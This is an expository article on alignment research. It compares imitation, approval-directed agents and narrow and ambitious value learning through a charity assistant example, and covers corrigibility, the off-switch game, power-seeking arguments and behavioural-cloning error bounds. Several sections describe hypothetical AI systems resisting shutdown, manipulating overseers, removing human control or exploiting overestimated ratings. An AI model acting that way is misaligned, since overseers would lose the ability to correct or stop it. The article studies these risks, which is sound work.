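# Imitating people or serving their short-term wants, instead of learning their long-term values

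## What an agent can learn from people

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards some end, such as sending messages, editing files or spending money, without a person directing each step. Its developers must decide what it should learn from the people it works for. It can learn to act as they would, learn what they want done next and do it, or learn what they value over years and decades and pursue that, with or without further instructions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about which of these an agent should learn. Some think the first two are safer, because an agent that gets them slightly wrong does less harm.

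Suppose the director of a charity that runs a food bank gives an AI assistant access to her email and calendar. On Thursday she asks it to book a venue for Tuesday. Twelve trustees are coming to approve the winter budget, and one of them uses a wheelchair. For past meetings she has usually written to the church hall round the corner, which charges £80, and sometimes to the public library, which lends out a room for free.

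### Policies, rewards and horizons

At any moment the assistant faces some situation, or state, which here consists of the inbox, the calendar and the director's request. It then takes an action, such as emailing the church hall. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. If the director needs a room and writes to the church hall 70% of the time and the library 30% of the time, her policy in that state gives these actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. People have policies too, so a program can learn a person's policy.

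*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways to train a policy, which differ in the feedback a human expert gives. In reinforcement learning, the expert evaluates the agent's actions. Each evaluation is turned into a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that lead to high rewards more likely. In imitation learning, the expert demonstrates the task, and training reduces the difference between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrations.

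Rewards arrive over time, so a designer has to settle how much a later one counts. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's return from time t onwards is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which comes to 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The discount factor therefore sets a rough horizon: how far ahead the consequences lie that training rewards the agent for. A designer can also fix the horizon by ending the task at a set time. If the reward depends on whether the trustees had a room on Tuesday, the assistant's horizon is five days. If it depends on the charity's income in 2036, the horizon is about ten years. Myopic training is the limiting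 case, in which an action never earns reward for its effects on later steps.

Reward is easy to confuse with utility. A utility function describes how an agent ranks possible final outcomes, giving better ones higher numbers. An agent maximises expected utility when it always picks the plan with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Reward is a signal that shapes a policy during training, and training on it does not guarantee that the finished agent will rank outcomes by that reward.

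Imitation learning needs neither notion. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as approximating an expert's policy from a record of the expert's behaviour. The simplest record is a list of states, each paired with the action the expert took there. The person or policy that produced the record is the demonstrator, and the agent trained on it is the imitator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitator is, by design, not generally supposed to outperform its demonstrator. They also distinguish learning how an expert does a task from learning why. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses why by inferring from the behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

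### Means and ends

The director wants a room so that the trustees can meet and approve a budget, which will keep the food bank open so that it can feed people. Her reasons eventually stop at something she wants for its own sake, which is called a terminal goal (philosophers often say "final goal"). The room is an instrumental preference, something she wants as a means to a further end.

An instrumental preference lasts only as long as the goal it serves. If the trustees cancel, the director no longer wants a room, but an assistant that had learned to value bookings for their own sake would keep making them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more perverse case, in which a person's terminal goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown then have instrumental value, and an agent that receives proxy reward for each step has an incentive to stay on so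 that it can keep taking them.

### Four assistants and one booking

An assistant that imitates the director does what she would do. It writes to the church hall about seven times in ten, in her style, and accepts the £80. If she tends to forget about step-free access until the day before, a faithful imitator will also leave it until then.

An approval-directed agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly. The assistant might predict that the director would give a high rating to an email asking the library about its free room and wheelchair access, a middling one to the usual note to the church hall, and a low one to paying a deposit without checking with her. So it emails the library. The director might not have thought of the library herself, but she can tell that it is a sensible suggestion. The assistant is still limited by her foresight, because it ranks actions by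 her opinion of them and not by a separate goal for how the meeting should turn out.

As a narrow value learner, the assistant works out what she is trying to do. She wants a room for twelve on Tuesday, with a ramp, at no more than the usual price, and she doesn't want to upset the hall's caretaker, whom she has known for years. The assistant can then use methods she would never use herself, such as checking every public room in town within a minute. It can also tell her that the library closes at five on Tuesdays and the meeting starts at six, which she would immediately recognise as a mistake in her plan.

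An ambitious value learner uses the director's letters, spending and career to estimate what she wants the world to be like in the long run, perhaps a town where no family goes short of food, and picks whatever serves that best. It may still book the library for Tuesday's meeting. But if it calculates that the trustees are about to approve a bad budget, it may put off the meeting and open merger talks with a larger charity, without further instruction from her. In an ordinary week all four assistants could well send the same email, so only an unusual week or a mistake by the director would show which one she had.

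### Christiano's distinction and what became of it

The terms "narrow" and "ambitious" come from a 2015 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, preserved as Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which describes them as two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to continue without that person. If humanity vanished tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow learner learns subgoals and instrumental values. Christiano's examples were scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone and fixing a software bug without adding new ones. A narrow learner does not try to serve the person's long-term values by pursuing short-term goals wildly different from the person's own. Christiano thought most people working on safety had the ambitious project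 in mind, while most practitioners had the narrow one. He defended the narrow project but granted that it might not be enough, because a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and people would eventually want to use them.

In a companion essay, also on Arbital, Christiano grouped narrow value learners with approval-directed agents and imitation learners under the name "act-based agents". In this account, all three designs focus on the short-term instrumental preferences of their users. Christiano was unsure where the boundary lay. A person watching a machine play chess can have preferences about the next move, about keeping a bishop, about winning, about the respect that winning brings the research team, and about living a fulfilling life. Preferences can be narrower still, about single steps in the reasoning that produces a move. Many things change together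 along that scale, and Christiano could not say which of them mattered for safety. The director's preferences span a similar range, from the wording of an email to hunger in the town.

Later writers used the terms differently. Rohin Shah's 2019 essay *What is narrow value learning?* defined narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. This definition is based on behaviour, and imitation is its simplest example. Christiano's definition concerns the learning of instrumental goals, so it would arguably exclude imitators and approval-directed agents. When a commenter pointed this out, Shah replied that the overlap in terms was deliberate. He said the two definitions described the same thing in different ways, because a good enough imitator would have to learn instrumental goals anyway.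 Narrowness in Shah's sense is also a matter of degree. A system that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, one that learns their life goals is much less so, and one that behaves well on every possible input closely resembles ambitious value learning.

Christiano's essay on act-based agents used "narrow" and "short-term" almost interchangeably to describe preferences. According to Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, a guide to Christiano's research programme, he later stopped endorsing that usage and applied "narrow" to a kind of value learning instead. Dai's list also records a shift in what "preference" meant. If someone asks the director now, she will say "the church hall, please", which is her elicited preference. If she had an hour to think and could see the prices and opening times, she might want something else for Tuesday, which would be her preference on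 reflection. Both are short-term because they concern what to do next, but they can call for different emails. According to Dai, Christiano usually meant preferences on reflection, and most people had come to use "act-based" for an AI that serves short-term preferences of this kind, which is more demanding than copying a person's actions.

### Why long-term targets cause worry

Much of the concern about agents with long-term goals rests on an argument that Bostrom (2012) put into its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The obvious one is staying in operation. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) adds resources, information and protection of one's goals from tampering, and observes that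 most if not all of these can count as forms of power. An assistant set on ending hunger in the town would do better with a bigger budget and access to the trustees' accounts, and worse if the director replaced it in January. An assistant that only has to fill Tuesday evening has little use for any of that, although it too must keep running until the library replies.

An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step loses all its later rewards if it is switched off. With a discount factor of γ, those rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ) in total. The loss grows as the agent's horizon lengthens, rising from 0 at γ = 0 to 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) develops a similar model, in which a sufficiently patient agent has a strong incentive to remove human control before anyone can use it. The model assumes that the agent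 cares only about its own reward.

Researchers dispute how far the argument applies beyond such agents. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, and shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most of the functions drawn. But in many choices, neither option gives more power in any sense that holds across goals, so the result yields no prediction. It is more predictive when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because people have other goals that rule it out. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and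 Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that it takes substantial further assumptions to get from the usefulness of self-preservation to catastrophic resistance to shutdown.

These objections count against the claim that almost any capable agent will try to take over. They don't refute the weaker claim that an agent with a distant, open-ended goal has more to gain from power than one with a short, limited task, so more depends on whether its other values restrain it. A defender of ambitious value learning can answer that an agent with the director's values would also have her scruples. But the agent would have to learn those scruples accurately, including how they apply in situations she has never faced.

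Christiano doubted that this was feasible. People are uncertain about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and they answer simple questions about it inconsistently. A long-term planner would also need a view on population ethics (how to value lives that may or may not come to exist), on which creatures matter, and on technologies nobody has invented. The director's emails show which hall she likes, but not whether she would let a hundred families go short this winter to fund a campaign that might end the need for food banks in twenty years. She may not have an answer to that question. Shah makes the general point that people have not yet developed criteria for judging truly novel situations. In the discussion under Shah's earlier essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah and several readers agreed that even a person's considered goals can depend on which moral arguments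 they happen to hear. To do better than the director, an agent must also decide which of her past choices were mistakes, and it cannot tell that from her behaviour alone.

### Where present language models fit

Current language models combine several of these designs. Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it by human writers, which amounts to imitating a very large number of people. They then train it further on rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common recipe, which treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action. A reward model learns from people's comparisons between pairs of responses, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score higher. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy close to a reference policy, typically a frozen copy of the pre-trained model, as *LLMs are Greedy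 Agents* (2025) notes. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The score usually covers a complete response, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), so this stage resembles approval direction in which the act is a whole reply and the horizon is the end of that reply. No deployed frontier model is a pure imitator, a pure approval-directed agent or a pure value learner, so experiments on these models test each design only in combination with the others.

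## Why near-term targets are thought to be safer

Any model a machine learns of a person will contain mistakes. Christiano argued that an agent serving someone's short-term preferences will mostly make mistakes that the person can notice and correct. A mistake about someone's long-term values can instead give a capable agent a reason to resist correction.

### How wrong the model can be

Christiano's argument in *Act based agents*, an essay preserved on Arbital, starts from the premise that an agent needs to know little about people to rule out the worst actions. An assistant could misjudge the director's budget, manners and trustees and still recognise that killing her is not something she would do, approve of or want as a step towards Tuesday's meeting. To get this wrong, it would need a wildly mistaken model of her or a fault in its basic design.

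Most mistaken models are less extreme than that. An assistant with a roughly right model of the director will predict that she wants it to ask when it is unsure, and that she would object if it manipulated her. So it asks, and her answers improve its model. Christiano describes the right interpretation of human preferences as lying in "a massive crater" of good-enough ones that all lead to the same place in the long run, so developers only need to start with one of them.

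An ambitious value learner doesn't tend to correct its errors in this way. Suppose it gives the right weight to the number of meals the food bank serves and none to how the people eating them feel about it. This error may be no larger than a misjudgement about the church hall, but nothing about it prompts the agent to ask. If the director tries to change the agent's goal, the food bank will serve fewer meals, so the agent's current goal gives it a reason to resist her.

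Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought Christiano was too optimistic. He argued that a program that predicts people might conclude that they do and approve of whatever maximises expected utility, define "utility" slightly wrongly, and predict that the director would approve of something that kills her. In comments preserved on Arbital, Christiano replied that this would be an obviously terrible prediction, so the dispute was about how hard it is for a machine to notice that a prediction is terrible, or at least doubtful. People find this easy, but being human gives them an advantage over a machine in judging predictions about people.

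In another exchange, Christiano argued that an agent which mispredicts people will do things they don't quite want for a while, which is far from competently pursuing an alien goal. That seems right for a single error about a room booking, but it is less reassuring when one wrong guess leads to something irreversible. Yudkowsky later pointed out that a mistake can look absurd to a person and still be reasonable for a machine. In the example, a person can look into ten barrels and an AI cannot. Nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" for each, so the AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which the person can see holds white ones.

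Yudkowsky also worried about small omissions that add up. Suppose the director has a 1% chance of stopping at each message to check the charity's bank balance. An assistant that always takes her most likely action will never check, while she has a 63% chance of checking at least once in a hundred messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An assistant that samples from her policy, taking each action as often as she would, checks as often as she does.

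### Control as something people want now

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) extended the argument. He used the term for a broad disposition to keep people informed, in control and able to correct or stop the agent, whereas researchers often apply it to narrow behaviours such as respecting an off switch.

People have short-term preferences about their assistants as well as about rooms. The director wants to know what the assistant has sent in her name, and she wants it to stop when she tells it to. An agent that serves her short-term preferences serves these too. If she is unhappy, on average, with how much control it leaves her, then by definition it has misread what she wants. Christiano concluded that an act-based agent needs no special machinery to be corrigible. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that it turn off. The same reasoning applies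 to the standard argument that agents will protect their goals from change. An overseer has preferences about whether the agent does that, and an act-based agent takes them into account.

Christiano then claimed that corrigibility tends to reinforce itself. An agent with a distorted version of someone's values will usually build successors that share the distortion. Even if a corrigible agent has only an approximate idea of its overseer's preferences, it wants its successors to share the real ones, because it can tell that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the middle after a stumble, while others imagined them walking on a balance beam.

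The case for near-term targets depends heavily on how easily an agent can predict that someone will object to manipulation. Christiano thought it easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise the deception, and expected such judgements to improve as agents became more capable. But he granted that the claim mostly covers situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility cannot protect against a failure in the learning itself. The claim also holds only if the overseer wants a corrigible agent. Christiano had in mind the preferences she would have on reflection, so an agent might infer that she would ultimately rather it did not defer to her on some matter. If it were wrong, she could lose some of the control she was supposed to have to fix the mistake.

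### Choosing the best plan or a typical one

How much harm an error does also depends on how the agent uses its model to choose actions. In the comments on Arbital, Ryan Carey agreed that if an agent samples from the actions people take, actions near good-enough human behaviour might also be good. But Carey warned that an agent that searches for the best action could still choose extreme ones that nobody foresaw.

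A small calculation shows why. Suppose the assistant generates a million plans for Tuesday's meeting and gives each one a score

S = V + e

where V is what the plan is really worth to the director and e is an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that all the plans are equally good. If the assistant picks a plan at random, the average error in its score is zero. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it picks the largest of a million errors, which is 4.86 on average. It overrates its choice by nearly five standard deviations. With ten plans to choose from, the figure is 1.5, and with a thousand it is 3.2, so a longer search makes the bias worse.

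This overconfidence is harmless when the plans are equally good, but harmful when bad plans have larger errors. Suppose 999,000 of the plans are ordinary ones worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. The other 1,000 are strange plans worth −10, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5 because nobody has rated anything like them. The best ordinary plan will score about 4.9, and the best strange plan about −10 + 5 × 3.24, or 6.2. An agent that picks the plan with the top score will therefore choose a strange one about three times in four, while an agent that picks at random will do so one time in a thousand.

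An imitator samples from its model of what the director would do, in which strange plans should be rare. That model can be wrong, but the imitator does not search for its errors. A maximiser can protect itself by lowering the scores it trusts least. A commenter under *Corrigibility* suggested rating each plan near its plausible worst case, several standard deviations below the central estimate. Subtracting three standard deviations would leave the best ordinary plan at 1.9 and the best strange one at −8.8. This works only if the agent knows which scores have large errors, and it is least likely to know that about unfamiliar plans.

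Some act-based agents therefore still have this problem. An approval-directed agent searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, so it will tend to pick actions whose ratings it has overestimated. A narrow value learner has the same problem if it searches for the plan that best serves the director's present aims. The damage may be smaller if the task is modest, since there is a limit to how good the result can be, but a plan can still score well by satisfying the literal wording of the task in a harmful way. Of the designs Christiano grouped together, only an imitator that samples its actions avoids selecting for error altogether.

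### Assistance games and the off switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps the long-term target but makes the agent uncertain what that target is. A person and a machine both work for the person's utility, which the machine has to learn from the person's behaviour. Russell's group calls this an assistance game, and its technical name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

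Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple version to study whether such a machine would let someone switch it off. A robot has thought of an action that is worth U to a human, and it has a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

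Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad for the human.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and the booking is then worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 =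 18, so Rob asks.

As Rob grows more confident, it has less reason to ask. If it believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90, then booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with some small probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she isn't honest with herself. Asking and then doing as she says is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the first, vaguer belief, Rob would go on asking until about 31% of her answers were misleading. Rob's deference depends heavily on what it believes before hearing from her (its prior). Neth objects that this prior is presumably as hard to specify as the reward function the scheme was meant to avoid specifying.

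Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that deference depends on the human choosing well. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off, because the car knows where it is going and the toddler has poor judgement. They also found that designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because more doubt than its evidence justifies makes it less useful, even though it strengthens the robot's incentive to defer to people.

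An act-based agent can have a reason to ask besides gaining information. The director's assistant may be confident that she will like the hotel, but it can also be confident that she wouldn't want it to spend the charity's money without checking. It can therefore keep deferring to her even when it has nothing left to learn about hotels. But this depends on its having learned that she wants it to check. If it has learned the wrong rule about when to check, calculating the value of information won't make up for that.

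### Once the agent has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an agent thinks that the director's true values are equally likely to be A or B, and that she knows which. A compromise between them would score 40 either way. If she switches the agent off and pursues her values herself, the result will score 60, so the agent lets her. But if it could stay on, watch her until it knew which was right, and then pursue those values more effectively than she can, it might score 90. It would then have a reason to resist shutdown even before it had learned her values.

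This would be tolerable if the agent were sure to end up with the right values, but it is dangerous if the agent doesn't consider those values possible. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and would like to learn more about it, but it has no doubts about the paperclips. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano similarly argues that if an agent defers only because deferring helps it serve long-term values, a slight difference between the values it infers and those the overseer would endorse on reflection can make the two adversaries.

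Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem is the prior. If the agent gives the true values some probability and reasons well, then it will usually be right when it concludes that shutdown would be bad for people. Christiano largely agreed that the difficulty lies there, but said this means that even if the agent is uncertain about values, designers must still find a learning procedure that would arrive at the right ones. A contributor to *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concedes that uncertainty matters only while the agent has something left to learn. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that even an agent that has learned the right values is merely indifferent to asking, since it already knows the answer and asking has no drawback in the model. Any real drawback, such as losing the room while the director is in a meeting, would make it stop asking.

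According to Christiano, Russell hopes research on human minds can keep pace with AI, so that each generation of machines has a good enough account of human values. That may work for a while, but safety would then depend mainly on that research, and the agent's uncertainty would add protection only between one improvement and the next.

### Goals borrowed from someone else

The case for near-term targets assumes that an act-based agent differs from an agent with goals of its own. Wei Dai questioned this in an exchange with Rohin Shah. People pursue goals, Dai observed, so an imitator that can predict what they would do in a new situation seemingly has to do the same kind of goal-directed reasoning. Shah answered that an aligned assistant is not really directed at its user's current goal. If the user takes up a different goal, the assistant switches too, so it has less reason to protect the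 first one. An assistant that is unsure what its user would do also has a reason to check before it gathers resources or avoids shutdown.

Another participant asked whether Shah meant the finished neural network or a system that continues to learn from the person. The participant said that a network trained while someone pursued one goal would probably keep pursuing that goal after the person changed their mind. Shah agreed and said he meant a system that keeps learning. For example, an assistant whose training ended in June may not follow the director when she changes her plans in July, unless it has learned to take its goals from her current instructions.

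Dai thought approval direction was riskier than narrow imitation, because the agent searches for plans that score well on an estimate of what people would approve of, and a hard search may find errors in both the estimate and people's judgement. Shah asked whether an imitator would reproduce the same flaws. Dai replied that people don't search hard enough to stray far from the situations in which their judgement works. The calculation with a million plans supports Dai, because it shows that a flaw that hardly affects an ordinary plan can decide which plan is chosen.

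Sceptics have also objected that an approval-directed agent still takes the action with the highest score. IssaRice collects several such doubts and Christiano's replies in *Possibility of act-based agents*. Christiano suggested applying approval to the agent's internal reasoning as well as its outward actions. An agent built this way would have no reason to look for flaws in the ratings, since nobody would approve of looking for them.

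In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes takes up a distinction made by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the rating its human director will eventually give has an incentive to manipulate her. If it instead maximises the score she would give a plan now, it gains nothing from manipulating her, because she has not been brainwashed yet and would give a plan to brainwash her a low score. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such an agent. Nobody can personally judge the millions of plans it would consider, so a learned model would have to stand in for the director, and the agent's search could find plans that the model wrongly scores highly. The model would also have no more foresight than she does. Whether training might give an act-based agent hidden aims of its own is a separate question.

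### Whether corrigibility lasts

Yudkowsky's deeper doubt is about corrigibility itself. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints MIRI material from 2025, calls it "anti-natural" because capable agents solve problems by getting around obstacles, including people who try to correct them. An AI trained to seem corrigible may learn only an imitation of corrigibility that looks right in training but fails when the AI becomes more capable.

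MIRI's researchers came to this view partly through simple mathematical models. In one, an agent pursues a goal U₁, such as following instructions, until someone presses a button, and then pursues a goal U₂, such as shutting down cleanly. If it expects to score 8 on U₁ or 10 on U₂, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Rescaling the goals so that both are worth 10 removes this incentive, but it returns if a setback lowers the expected score on U₁.

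Others have since made progress on models of this kind. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent separate utility terms for deference, keeping its off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. These terms are strictly ranked, so success at the task cannot compensate for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where it sees only part of the situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes predicting the reward an agent would get if it could refuse an update to its goal at no cost, and basing its reward for accepting the update on that prediction, so that it loses nothing by accepting. In two experiments in simple grid worlds, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended. These results weaken the claim that corrigibility can't be described precisely. It is harder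 to establish whether developers can reliably train corrigibility into a very capable system, and a proof about an agent with the right utility terms doesn't show that they can.

Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how an agent would hold such a principle. Yudkowsky feared that an AI might reconsider a simple rule of deference once it became more intelligent, and draw an extreme conclusion from it. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather than to be a rule the agent could reconsider. He thought people could teach corrigibility by supervising the steps of the agent's reasoning.

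In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that testing could confirm this in time. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks, but they can't find out there whether the hull would survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI in early testing is in a very different situation from one that has run large research projects, helped redesign itself and thought hard about its own motives. Training against each bad behaviour that testers find may remove the cause or may only teach the AI to pass the test. A cooperative AI can report the flaws it notices, but it has to guess at the effects of future changes, much as its developers do. Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is almost certain to fail.

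That estimate comes from imagining flaws that testing would miss and judging how likely each one is, a method that Gillen admits could err in either direction. The argument also applies to ambitious value learners, whose values would have to survive the same changes. An agent confident in slightly wrong values would also have less reason to help anyone find the error. So even if Gillen is right, the argument supports waiting until engineers understand these systems better, and gives no reason to prefer a long-term target in the meantime.

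## Training an imitator and limiting its mistakes

An imitator that samples its actions from a model of the demonstrator still acts on the model's errors, even though it does not search for them. Over a long task, even a small error can lead the imitator into situations the demonstrator never faced. Much of the theory of imitation learning concerns how quickly the damage grows and how much help from the demonstrator is needed to limit it.

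### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning. Developers use a record of the demonstrator's work to train a model, usually a neural network, to predict her action in each state. They adjust the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. Once the loss is low on examples held back from training, they deploy the model, and it takes the actions it predicts. The director's assistant could learn this way from a few years of her sent mail.

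The assistant's mistakes change which messages it receives next, unlike those of a spam filter, which learns in much the same way. If the assistant wrongly tells the caretaker the meeting is on Wednesday, the caretaker will write back about Wednesday. The director never made that mistake, so her record has no example of how to answer such a reply, and the assistant is more likely to get its next message wrong too.

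Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits. Until its first mistake, the imitator stays in states of that kind, so the chance that it ever makes a first mistake is at most the sum of its error rates over the T steps, which is Tε. In the worst case, every step from then on has a cost of 1, which adds at most T. Multiplying the two gives

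J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost.

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost could be as high as 1,000, which is the most the task can cost, so the bound guarantees nothing for an imitator that is right 99.9% of the time. The bound is somewhat pessimistic at this length. If the imitator has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and one mistake spoils everything after it, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 368. On shorter tasks, though, that number does grow roughly with the square of T. It averages 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for a task of 200, nearly four times as many. Testers can check for this pattern by running the imitator on tasks of different lengths. If errors are compounding, performance gets worse on longer tasks even though accuracy on the demonstrator's own records stays the same.

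### Asking about the imitator's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers start with an ordinary clone. They let it act, note the states it reaches, and ask the demonstrator what she would do in each. They add her answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat, keeping whichever policy does best in validation. The director would read the caretaker's reply about Wednesday and write the correction she would send, and the next version of the assistant would learn from it.

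To see what this gains, imagine replacing the demonstrator with the imitator one step at a time, starting from the first. Each replacement changes one action, in a state that the imitator reached by itself. Let ε now be the error rate in those states. With probability ε the new action is a mistake, and it adds at most u to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up T replacements gives

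J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε

With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 1,000 before. If recovering from a mistake adds up to 10, then u = 10 and the extra cost is at most 10. But if some mistakes can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the old one. The director can correct a wrong date and apologize, but she may never get back a deposit that the assistant has paid to a fraudster.

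The ε in this bound is the error rate of the best single policy on all the data that DAgger collects, and the number of rounds needed to reach it grows roughly in proportion to uT. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash is harmless because the game can start again. In the charity's case, the flawed early versions would be writing to a real caretaker.

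### Losses, policies and continuous actions

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked whether an imitator really needs this kind of interaction to avoid the T² penalty. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the model log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the action the demonstrator took. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's shortfall in total reward is at most

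8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between, and R is the range of the total reward. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear in the formula, but if every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair.

This doesn't contradict the older bound, which holds for any given error rate. The newer proof measures errors by whole runs instead of single steps. If the imitator departs from the demonstrator in only 1% of runs, it loses at most 1% of the available reward, or 10 out of 1,000. To guarantee the same limit with the older bound, T²ε, the error rate would have to be one in 100,000 steps. Training on the log loss reduces the chance of any departure during a run, and the number of runs needed doesn't grow with their length.

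The result depends on conditions that a real assistant might not meet. One of the policies the learner can choose must match the demonstrator exactly, a condition called realisability. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, because learning a separate policy for each step brings back the dependence on T². Finally, the demonstrator must be consistent, but the director writes to the hall 70% of the time and the library 30%. For demonstrators who vary like this, Foster and colleagues showed that the number of recorded runs may have to grow with T² when every step carries reward, and that asking questions doesn't help in the worst case. If no single action makes much difference to the total reward, the number of runs needed grows only with T.

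Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the shortfall. The shortfall did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice. They built a task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. An imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do needs to learn only the correction.

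These arguments apply only if the imitator chooses exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. It can do that with words or chess moves, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error after T steps of deployment is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The error grows even though disturbances in these systems die away on their own, because the recordings fit two versions of the system, and a policy that keeps one version steady can destabilise the other.

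No method that learns only from recordings can avoid this growth in errors if the policy it produces is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same random noise in every state. In simulations, an ordinary clone eventually strayed further than a controller that did nothing. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and they improved further when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states, but that no method can succeed from recordings alone if the system may be unstable. These results describe worst cases, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments, which also has continuous actions, did not show this growth in errors.

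### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

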